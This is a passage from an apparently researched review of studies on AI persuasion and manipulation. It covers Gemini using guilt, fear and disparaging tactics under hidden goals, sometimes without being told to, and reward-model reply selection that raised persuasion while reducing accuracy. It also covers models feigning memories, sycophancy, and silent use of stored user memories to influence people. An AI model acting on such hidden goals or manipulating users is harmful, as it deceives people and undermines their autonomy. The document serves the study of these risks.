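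The share of people who encountered a tactic must be higher than the share of replies that contained one. If tactics occurred independently in each reply, a five-reply conversation would have a 37% chance of containing at least one in the goal-only group (1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵) and an 84% chance in the manipulation group. These figures would be lower if tactics clustered in particular conversations, and higher if conversations were longer.

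Much of the manipulation that Gemini used without being told to may come from having a hidden goal. The researchers also generated conversations between Gemini and a language model playing the participant. When they asked Gemini only to help this simulated person decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. When they gave it a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, 22.3% did, and when they added those instructions, 64.5% did.

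All these figures depend on how accurately the checking model classified the replies. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. When experts and laypeople judged a small number of the difficult replies, they agreed no more often than chance. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but mistakes in borderline cases probably don't explain a threefold difference between two groups that the same model checked.

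### More manipulation without more persuasion

In the policy studies, the share of Gemini's replies with manipulative tactics more than tripled when it was told to manipulate. But the manipulation group and the goal-only group had almost the same results on all four outcomes, with no statistically significant differences. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model's propensity to manipulate does not consistently predict how well it changes minds.

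One possible reason is that manipulative tactics, such as making someone feel guilty, leave less room for facts and arguments. The experiments with debaters suggest that the amount of information matters a good deal. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Gemini conversations.

Instructions to manipulate did make a significant difference in three of the twelve outcomes. They helped Gemini strengthen beliefs about investments, and both strengthen and flip beliefs about health. The researchers did not count tactics in the investment and health studies because they had tested the checking model only on policy conversations, so we don't know whether the tactics were responsible.

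Another plausible explanation for the results in the health studies is that the instructions to manipulate helped mainly by making Gemini livelier. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on medical topics made Gemini stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made it less engaging. Participants rated its knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 in the manipulation group and 2.8 in the goal-only group, and its helpfulness at 3.2 and 2.7.

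The policy studies could also have missed a modest effect. Gemini flipped the beliefs of 49% of people in the manipulation group and 46% in the goal-only group. Each figure is based on roughly 500 people, so the difference has a margin of error of about six points either way, and manipulation might change the minds of several more people in every hundred.

Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction Gemini was arguing for, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more change in belief. But the researchers did not assign these tactics at random. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, and that resistance would explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of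 these patterns may be due to chance.

### Reading influence from transcripts

Someone who judges a model's influence by reading its conversations can overestimate or underestimate it. A conversation full of appeals to guilt and fear may have had no effect. In the goal-only group, about 91% of replies contained none of the eight tactics, yet Gemini won over 46% of its opponents on policy, compared with 31% for the cards.

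Tests that count attempts at persuasion also don't measure how many people would be persuaded. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes an August 2025 test in which several leading models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects. Such a test is useful for showing whether a model will try to persuade people of a conspiracy theory.

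Replacing human participants with simulated ones can also distort measurements of a model's propensity to manipulate. Gemini used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two converse. But they could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no human would read the replies, so the cause is uncertain.

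Users also can't be relied on to notice a hidden goal. In the policy studies, Gemini secretly argued for one side in both the goal-only group and the manipulation group. When participants rated how far it had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", it still averaged 3.7 out of 5 in the goal-only group and 3.5 in the manipulation group.

Transcripts are the right evidence for whether a model tries to manipulate people, which matters even when the attempt fails. But measuring the model's influence requires comparing people who talked to it with similar people who did not.

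### A comparison with cards

No human manipulators took part in these studies, so they measure AI's ability to manipulate people but not whether it does so better than humans. Researchers could test this by giving salespeople the same hidden goals and chat window, paying them for results, and comparing them with Gemini. The closest existing evidence is the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, where Claude misled quiz takers more than paid human persuaders did, though arguing for a wrong answer differs from exploiting someone's guilt or fear.

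The cards are also a limited substitute for an active control, because they were persuasive and no group had a neutral conversation. Nobody knows how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Gemini's effect could be larger compared with no persuasion than compared with the cards.

The comparison also doesn't show which of Gemini's abilities mattered. A chatbot can answer questions and respond to objections, and five or more replies may contain much more information than six short cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth helped people engage with the technical details of the investments. Memory of individual participants can't have mattered much, since each had only one conversation with Gemini. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so the studies provide no evidence on whether any effects lasted.

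Ethical limits on the experiments may have made Gemini look less dangerous than it is. The researchers could not cause serious harm or use their most aggressive instructions on real people, and they did not try to exploit particularly vulnerable people. A malicious operator would ignore these limits, but would have to find people willing to talk for five exchanges without pay.

### Thresholds and rules

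Developers and regulators disagree about how to handle this ability. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for it, so even an odds ratio of 4.76 does not establish whether a model has reached it. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk until April 2025, when it cut the list to three in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It has since said it is rewriting that document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the EU, as Akbulut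 and colleagues explain, the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes partly to meet the code, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no specific capability levels for it and favors monitoring after release over testing before. Monitoring may well catch a coordinated influence campaign, but chat logs alone are not enough to determine how many people it persuaded.

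## Predicting people and choosing what to say

The AI systems that beat champion debaters had no separate way to predict how a listener would react. If prediction is a source of influence, adding a separate predictor should make an AI more persuasive. This may not work if AI doesn't predict people especially well, or if better predictions don't help it choose what to say.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

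*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on plain-English transcripts of 160 experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the transcript recorded which key each person pressed and how many points they won. The researchers trained the model to predict only people's responses, not the wording of the instructions.

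They then tested it on participants whose data they had held back. For each choice, they took the probability that the model had given to what the person actually did, and calculated

score = −(average of the natural logarithm of that probability).

Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models from the psychological literature (lower is better). This means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made (e^−0.44 = 0.64), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. This is a real improvement, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unpredicted, and some of that is probably noise that no system could predict.

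Centaur also did well after some changes to the experiments, such as replacing the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets or adding a third slot machine to the usual two. It did worse on logic questions based on the American Law School Admission Test. Its score of 1.65 was better than Llama's 1.92, but it corresponds to a probability of only 19% for the answers people chose. If the questions kept the test's usual five options, assigning each an equal probability would have given 20%.

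These comparisons are with other models, so they don't establish that Centaur predicts people better than people do. The closest test used four economic games in which participants guessed the choices of other people or a computer program. Centaur, playing the participant, was right about people 64% of the time and about the program 35% of the time. Human participants had shown the same pattern. A good imitation of a human guesser should show it too, so the result isn't evidence of superhuman insight.

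Critics have also found weaknesses in how Centaur imitates people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a trial on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to adapt when the rule for sorting cards changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and when Centaur took the test itself, it made far more errors than people do. It often kept using an old rule or stopped using the right one.

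Other critics dispute what Centaur reveals about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point using a task that distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two without any explicit mechanism for planning. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur isn't general, because every experiment gives it the same task of continuing a story about someone in an experiment. But the paper accepts that such models may get better at predicting people in experiments.

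A persuader could ignore most of this dispute, because a forecast can be useful without explaining why people behave as they do. The lack of a mechanism matters more in unfamiliar situations, where past patterns may no longer hold. The card-sorting result is a small example, and a persuader who tries a new approach may also create an unfamiliar situation.

### Forecasting what a message will do

Centaur forecasts what people will do, but a persuader needs to predict how saying something different would change people's responses. Randomised experiments are a good test of this because they measure that change.

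For *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to answer as a varied sample of Americans would after seeing the material from each experimental group. They calculated each predicted effect by subtracting one group's average simulated answer from the other's.

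GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when its training data ended, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised the answers. For 15 "megastudies", large experiments that compare many treatments, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Pooling usually cancels out some individual mistakes, so GPT-4 may well have forecast better than a typical individual.

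However, the predicted effects were too large. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, puts them at about twice the real ones. How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose three appeals would raise support for a charity by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model's forecasts are 2, 4 and 8. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the real effects, so a charity that wants the best appeal will choose correctly. But if an appeal is worth its cost only when it gains at least 3 points, a charity relying on the forecasts will wrongly use the second one as well.

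Ranking messages by their likely effect is enough for some harmful purposes. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 could help identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose among existing ones.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, also reported that GPT-4 forecast results about as well as experts. They collected forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. The ability can therefore improve sharply from one model to the next, and both models are now old.

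The average effect of a message is easier to forecast than how its effect differs from person to person. *The AI interviewer* summarises a project that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The project reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a message might persuade young people but irritate old people. Not all interactions concern differences between people, but a system that tailors its message to each person has to predict the ones that do.

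*The AI interviewer* also cites work in which language models predicted the results of 276 economic field experiments with about 78% accuracy but had more difficulty with complex social issues. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable, even though they sometimes come close to human behaviour. More data should improve predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for studies they had not seen.

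All of this concerns written material. Someone talking face to face also has to notice who is bored or about to interrupt, and AI systems were poor at this kind of perception in 2025. SciTechDaily's *AI Fails the Social Test* (2025), a press release from Johns Hopkins University, describes a test of more than 350 models. Participants watched three-second clips and rated features of the social interaction, such as whether the people in the clip were communicating. The participants mostly agreed with one another, but the models did not reliably predict their ratings.

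Language models predicted the human ratings better than video models did, but their task was easier because they read captions that people had written instead of interpreting the video themselves. Newer models have surpassed the ones tested, so the gap may be smaller today. Still, the result shows that a model can forecast a national survey but fail to tell whether two people are having a conversation.

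### Telling the model about the listener

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested directly whether information about the listener makes a chatbot more persuasive. Their three experiments, run before the contest with champion debaters, included more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and AI systems on 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The number of conversations is a safer measure of the study's size than the paper's total of 76,977 participants, which also appeared in the version published in *Science* and later needed correction.

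They tried three ways of personalising:

- They added the participant's initial attitude score, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and by personal details such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to a reward model, which used it in choosing among possible replies.

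In each case, they compared the result with conversations in which the model lacked this information. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method in any of the experiments added more than one point. The effect was real but small compared with most of the others they measured:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
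| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 pp |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Personalisation | 0.43 pp |

One likely reason is that every participant was already having a conversation. Someone who opposes a new railway because of the cost will probably mention the cost, so the chatbot can address it without having information about them beforehand. The experiment therefore measured what information gathered beforehand adds to what the listener volunteers. Conversation itself helped much more. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. Some of this may come from answering the person's objections, but a conversation also contains more material than a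 200-word message.

The experiments also used fairly little information about each person. Age, party and a short explanation of one opinion are much less than a friend of ten years would know. Stored histories of many earlier conversations might be more useful, but these experiments did not test them.

### Choosing the reply most likely to persuade

The reward model came closer to the idea of an AI that predicts reactions and acts on them. It worked as follows.

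1. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind, together with the person's attitude before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In a new conversation, each time the participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies in one experiment and 20 in another.
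4. The reward model scored every draft, and the software sent the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the process began again.

This increased the persuasiveness of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, by an average of 2.32 points. The smaller model's persuasiveness rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could have been chance. Comparing several possible replies thus worked better than copying replies that had persuaded other people.

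A little mathematics shows what limits the method. Suppose that possible replies to a remark differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of *s* points, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with the truth. If both follow a bell curve, the draft with the highest score beats an average draft by about

gain = r × s × m,

where *m* is the average height of the best of several random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. With invented values of r = 0.5 and s = 1, 12 drafts gain 0.81 points and 20 gain 0.93, so the eight extra drafts add only about a tenth of a point. Better predictions or more varied drafts would help more.

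The reward model added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 points in the other. The drafts it chose from may have been too similar. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leave less to choose between. The reward model also chose among drafts that all followed the same persuasion strategy. Letting it choose between, say, a story and a set of statistics would increase the variety and might increase the gain.

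The reward model also led the open models to make 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues see the extra information as an important reason for the extra persuasion, but their figures suggest that it is only part of the explanation. When they compared persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 claims account for 1.15 × 0.30 = 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. This estimate is rough because the effect of a claim may differ between settings, but the reward model probably also selected replies that were more persuasive in ways that the number of claims doesn't measure.

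The researchers randomly chose which conversations would use the reward model, so the experiment shows that prediction can make AI more persuasive. But the benefit was smallest for commercial models, the kind most people use.

### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Other researchers have reported stronger results for personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the best-known papers. In one of them, Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charitable giving. Messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the recipient influenced people significantly more than untailored ones. Personal information had more to add here than it would in a conversation, because participants only read messages and couldn't tell the AI about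 themselves as they went along.

In 2025 Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in an experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its success rate was 64.4%, and the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than with a human who lacked such information. The two numbers seem to describe the same result, because odds of 0.644 / 0.356 = 1.81 are 81% better than even. The comparison both replaces a human with an AI and adds personal information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, which is the kind of comparison that produced the 0.43 points.

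According to the Italian blog beppegrillo.it, a chatbot in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* gave people the same recommendation with different arguments. Some people heard arguments close to their own moral values, while others heard arguments that fit their outlook less well. The first group was more likely to accept the recommendation, was willing to pay more for the service, and felt better understood. The effect was strongest among people with firm political views.

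Comparing a well-matched message with a badly matched one can exaggerate the benefit of matching. If a neutral recommendation persuades 30% of people, one that fits their values persuades 33% and one that fits them badly persuades 24%, researchers who compare the last two will find a difference of 9 points. But a company that switches from neutral to matched wording will gain only 3. Knowing someone's values may therefore help more with avoiding a bad message than with improving on a neutral one.

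Hackenburg and colleagues also tested appeals to moral values, which worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This needn't contradict the *Scientific Reports* study, whose recommendations kept roughly the same content and changed only the framing. A chatbot that fills its replies with appeals to values in a political conversation has less room for evidence. Political opinions may also be harder to shift by framing than the choice of a service.

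Personalised text can also fail to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to enlarge the Supreme Court. All the AI-written texts drew on the reader's profile, but those by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, with a difference of −0.01 standard deviations. The experiment included no unpersonalised AI texts, so it can't show whether the profiles helped or hurt.

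Together, these studies suggest that personalisation helps most when the alternative is a fixed or badly chosen message, and less when the AI is already responding to what the person says.

### Does learning from text teach a model to intervene?

A language model learns mainly by reading what people have written, which is one reason to expect little from its social abilities, however advanced it becomes. Text rarely shows what people would have done if they had been told something else. To learn to change minds, the model would need to practice, either on a cheap substitute for people, such as another AI, or on a great many real people, which would be expensive. A program can learn from the clear results of a game such as Diplomacy, but most conversations don't have clear results.

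The distinction is sound, but how much it matters depends on how much practice a model needs. Models already do well without practice. In the final experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, commercial models without the reward model shifted attitudes by roughly 9 to 12 points. GPT-4 also forecast the effects of experimental treatments about as well as pooled human forecasters. Text evidently contains a lot about how people respond to arguments, perhaps because people write about what changed their minds and researchers publish their experiments.

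The reward model results show that practice helps. The 56,283 conversations, at nine minutes each, would take about 8,400 hours. If participants earned £12 an hour, as listeners did in the later contest with debaters, their time would cost about £100,000. This estimate excludes the time people spent answering survey questions and the researchers' computing costs. That is a lot of money for a local campaign but very little for a large AI company. Lack of practice is therefore a poor reason to expect AI systems to stay socially inept, although this amount of practice produced only a modest improvement.

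Learning from results doesn't always work, either. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded readers more than the other. This increased attitude change by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. An earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate persuasive arguments, had increased it by 0.30. Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite, a clear gain from the reward model and almost none from imitation. The starting points may explain some of the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the gain from imitation against a model they had just trained on conspiracy websites, and almost any training on good arguments might have improved that model.

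Ordinary product development may also give models practice at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed to be the same size. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the reward model produced. The researchers attribute the difference to the training OpenAI did after the model had learned from text, but the company has not disclosed what that training involved. Companies commonly use people's ratings of replies in such training, so a model can learn what pleases people without anyone trying to make it persuasive. We can only guess whether this happened with GPT-4o. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

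Chat services store far more conversations than any research project collects. In some, a user states an opinion, reads the case against it and then writes something like "you've convinced me". A company could search for these conversations and train a model on the replies that came before that message.

Such data would be less useful than their volume suggests. Most users don't state their beliefs before and after a chat. Those who say they've changed their minds may have been undecided, and those who were annoyed may just leave. A model trained on these records could learn which people are easily persuaded rather than what persuades people, which is the same mistake as ringing Anna. Companies can avoid this problem by randomly giving users different versions of a reply and comparing what they do next. But companies can most easily measure whether people click, pay or come back. A model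 trained on those results would learn to influence behaviour that matters to the company, and might change political beliefs only as a side effect.

### Ten steps ahead

The reward model chose one reply at a time. The more dramatic version of the claim involves long plans, in which an AI sets off a chain of events and foresees how each person will respond. Suppose it wants a manager to resign. It tells Carla a rumour, expecting her to repeat it to Dev, who will complain to the director, who will order an inquiry, and so on. If each prediction is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the whole chain of *n* steps goes as planned with probability pⁿ:

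- At 90% accuracy per step, ten steps succeed with probability 0.90¹⁰ = 35%.
- At 95% accuracy, they succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 60%.

If an AI predicts each step with 90% accuracy, its chance of getting every step right falls below 50% at the seventh step. Halving the error rate, to 95% accuracy, roughly doubles this to 14 steps, and 99% accuracy would extend it to about 69. Better accuracy could therefore let an AI predict people's behavior many more steps ahead, if people were that predictable.

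The results from Centaur suggest that long chains of predictions about people are usually unreliable. At the 64% accuracy it achieved in the economic games, the probability of ten correct predictions in a row would be about 1%. Those games took place in controlled experiments with a small set of possible choices. In ordinary life, people also fall ill, change jobs and hear things from others, and a system can't learn that one person is about to go on holiday by thinking harder about another.

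This kind of uncertainty limits the advantage of a better forecaster. Suppose a human predicts each step correctly 60% of the time and an AI 70%, and the remaining 30% is pure chance. A plan that needs ten correct predictions in a row would succeed 0.6% of the time for the human and 2.8% for the AI. The AI is more than four times as likely to succeed, but both plans would almost always fail.

The formula underestimates the chance of success when a plan can change. If Dev keeps the rumour to himself, the AI can try someone else, and there may be several ways to make a manager resign. A persuader in conversation sees each answer before choosing the next reply, so it only needs to predict the next step fairly well each time. Centaur's best-known scores also come from this easier task, predicting a person's next choice after seeing their actual choices so far. When the researchers let it run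 on its own choices instead, they checked whether its overall pattern of behaviour resembled that of people, not whether it could predict what one particular person would do.

Training an AI system for long-term influence is also hard, because the results arrive slowly. The reward model learned from attitudes measured straight after the conversation. In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The replies with the greatest immediate effect may not have the most lasting one. To train a reward model on lasting change, researchers would have to wait a month or more for every batch of results and find the same people again. By then, things other than the chatbot would also have changed some of those people's minds.

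## Remembering the other person

A persuader who talks to the same person for months can also use what that person said earlier. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments had at most a few facts about each listener, but an assistant can store a year of conversations. How much influence this adds depends on how much more the assistant remembers than a human would, and on how it uses what it remembers.

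### How much people remember

Psychologists test memory for conversation by recording people talking, asking them afterwards to report everything they can remember, and comparing the report with the recording. They count "idea units", the smallest pieces of talk that carry some information or feeling. *How We Remember Conversation* (Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018) reviews these experiments to help courts decide how far to trust witnesses. In one experiment (Stafford and Daly, 1984), people talked for seven minutes about whatever they liked. Five minutes later, they recalled 10% of the idea units on average. The best of the 128 participants recalled 40%, and the worst recalled nothing.

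In a follow-up study, *Conversational Memory* (1987), Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey reported that participants recalled about 10% of a conversation immediately and 4% a month later. The later accounts were also less accurate and contained more inferences and general descriptions.

Some newer studies found higher recall. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports an experiment with 60 group conversations, in which people recalled about 30% of what they had said themselves, 23% of what someone had said to them and 12% of what they had overheard. Only 4% of the idea units in their reports were wrong, though another 15% were commentary or guesses that went beyond the conversation. Older work found many more errors. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe an experiment by Ross and Sicoly in which people tested after three or four days recalled 3% of what their partner had said, and only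 56% of the statements they attributed to the partner were accurate. They often attributed to the partner something they had read before the conversation or had only inferred.

These percentages make human memory look less useful than it is. People given a specific reminder, such as a question about one topic, can recall much that they would not recall unprompted. They also remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than routine talk. An insurance salesman could forget 96% of a conversation and still remember the detail that helps him sell a policy, such as that the customer's daughter is learning to drive.

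### How an AI system remembers

A language model can use stored records only when they are in its input text, and developers have three main ways to put them there.

The simplest is to include the whole conversation. The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can read at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that some windows now exceed a million tokens. They collected two weeks of everyday chats from 38 American students, who averaged 34,416 tokens each, counting both their own messages and the chatbot's replies. At that rate, a million-token window would hold

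(1,000,000 / 34,416) × 2 weeks = 58 weeks of conversation.

But rereading a year of chat before every reply is slow and expensive. The second method is to store notes. A model writes a short profile of the user from past conversations, perhaps that she is a vegetarian and is worried about her thesis, and the software adds it to later ones. The third is retrieval, in which software searches the stored records for passages close in meaning to the user's latest message and gives the model only those. Notes leave things out, and a search can miss the passage that matters or return the wrong one.

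In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They connected the model to four memory systems and asked it questions about long conversations held over many sessions. An AI judge marked the answers. The best system, MEMOS, scored 78 out of 100, compared with 49 for ordinary retrieval. MEMOS did better when the answer was in a single passage (83) than on the test's open questions (57).

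"Near-perfect recall" therefore fairly describes what a computer can store, but not what GPT-4o-mini could find and use. Today's leading models are far more capable and may well make fewer mistakes, but we can't tell how many fewer from the scores of a small model from 2024.

MEMOS's 78 also isn't comparable to the 10% in the 1984 experiment, because the model answered specific questions while the human participants had to report whatever came to mind. A fair comparison would require asking the same questions of people who had taken part in the conversations. The gap is surely large after a month, when people can report almost nothing without prompting and the computer still has every word, but these experiments don't measure it.

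### Memory as a source of power

In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (2025), Dorri and Zwick, business scholars at the University of California, Riverside, propose a theory of what such a gap does. They start from the idea that forgetting is useful. Because friends and colleagues forget most of each other's mistakes, people can forgive, change and start again, and neither side can build up much of a case against the other. A relationship has a memory power asymmetry when one party is far better able to record, keep, find and connect what happened between them, and can use that history in ways the other can't.

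The theory divides superior memory into four dimensions. Persistence is how long memories last, accuracy is how closely they match what happened, and accessibility is how easily the holder can find the right one when it is needed. Integration is how well the holder can connect memories from different times and subjects. A shoebox of old letters is persistent and accurate, but it is hard to find a particular letter in it or to connect what different letters say.

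Dorri and Zwick then describe four routes from memory to power:

- Strategic use of the past. The AI chooses which episodes to bring up. A fitness assistant might remind someone that they felt worse the last time they skipped the gym for three weeks, and leave out the time they skipped it and felt fine.
- Control of the narrative. Whoever holds the record can say what happened, and the other party's recollection looks unreliable beside it.
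- Dependence. People who let an AI keep track of their plans and promises may come to need it, and they lose that history if they switch to a competitor.
- Accumulated vulnerability. Each conversation can add to the AI's picture of a person's fears, temptations and money troubles, and so of how someone could influence them.

In one of their scenarios, a customer contests a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, and the company answers with archived conversations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to Farah, a freelance designer, because her income is irregular. She remembers the bank's AI assistant telling her in March that freelance income would count. The bank searches its records and finds that the conversation took place in April, and that the assistant said freelance income could count if she had two years of tax returns, which she did not have.

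Farah was right that they had discussed it and that freelance income was acceptable in principle. But she got the month wrong and forgot a condition, so she now doubts the rest of what she remembers and drops the complaint. The bank has changed what she does without giving her any argument about whether the refusal was fair. All four dimensions of memory contributed. The record had lasted, it was accurate, and the bank could find it and connect it with her application.

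Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe a similar case involving a much more prominent witness, the former White House lawyer John Dean. In 1973 he testified that President Nixon, while discussing paying a million dollars in blackmail, had said the money was "no problem". Recordings later showed that Dean had the wrong date and that Nixon had not used those words. But Nixon did say that a million dollars could be found, in cash, and Dean was right about the essentials. Someone who held the tapes could have made an honest witness look like a liar by releasing only the passages that contradicted him.

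In Farah's case, the full record might also show that the bank was right. She is at a disadvantage because the bank chooses which passages to produce and she has nothing to check them against. A copy of the log would remove most of that disadvantage. The remedies Dorri and Zwick propose include access to records for both sides, automatic deletion of old records, and separate storage for subjects such as health and entertainment.

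The bank would have the same advantage if Farah had spoken to a human clerk on a recorded telephone line. Companies have kept customer records for decades, as Dorri and Zwick acknowledge. They argue that AI makes the imbalance worse because the assistant can quote those records and argue from them during the conversation. That is plausible, but much of the power still belongs to organisations that keep records, whether they employ humans or machines.

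To control the narrative, an assistant must also stick to the record, and some don't. Hu and colleagues tested whether models would pretend to remember plausible events that the user had never mentioned. On a scale where 100 means that the model always resisted, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without any stored memories and between 22 and 27 with them. Farah could perhaps have persuaded such an assistant that it had promised her the loan. The bank's log would still show otherwise, but within the conversation she would control the account of what had happened.

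Dorri and Zwick expect an AI system's superior memory to have more effect in long, intimate relationships with high stakes, such as those involving health or money, and when one assistant covers many parts of a person's life. They also expect people who are ill, in financial trouble or unsure of their own memory to be more susceptible. Controls that let users see and delete what the system has stored and strong data protection laws should both reduce the harm.

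None of this has been tested directly. Dorri and Zwick collected no data and present their expectations as propositions for others to examine. One proposition is that some AI memory improves well-being by reminding people of their commitments, but that many years of memory across every part of life makes them feel watched. They suggest comparing an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years. The theory is a useful list of things to measure, but we can't tell from it how large any of the four effects is, or whether they occur at all with present systems.

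### Being remembered by a machine

Remembering someone may also influence them by pleasing them. Most people like it when an acquaintance remembers their name or asks how an operation went, partly because remembering takes effort and so suggests that the acquaintance cares. A computer stores such details without effort, so people who understand this have less reason to feel flattered. They may feel flattered anyway, just as people enjoy a birthday card that they know a shop sent automatically.

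Users may also dislike being remembered. Dorri and Zwick cite marketing research in which customers appreciated relevant offers but felt vulnerable when they thought a company had gathered the information covertly. Jain and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers trained language models on participants' own social media posts. Many participants called the resulting systems creepy, invasive or uncanny. These studies concern personal data in general, so they are only indirect evidence about an assistant that remembers what users have told it. Users might object less to that, especially if they chose to turn the memory on.

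An AI can avoid this reaction by using what it knows without mentioning it. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user lost money in a risky investment. It could recommend a savings account by saying, "After what happened with your shares, you'd probably like something safer." Or it could begin with the account's safety and leave out the loss. The second approach gives up any goodwill that comes from being remembered, but it doesn't alarm the user, who also has less chance to notice that the assistant is using the memory. If memory does increase influence, it will matter a good deal whether the increase comes from mentioning the memory or from using it silently.

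### Memory and agreement

The evidence is better on how memory affects the AI. Many models become more likely to say what the user wants to hear when they have a profile of that user, which complicates the idea that an AI uses its memories to lead people where it wants.

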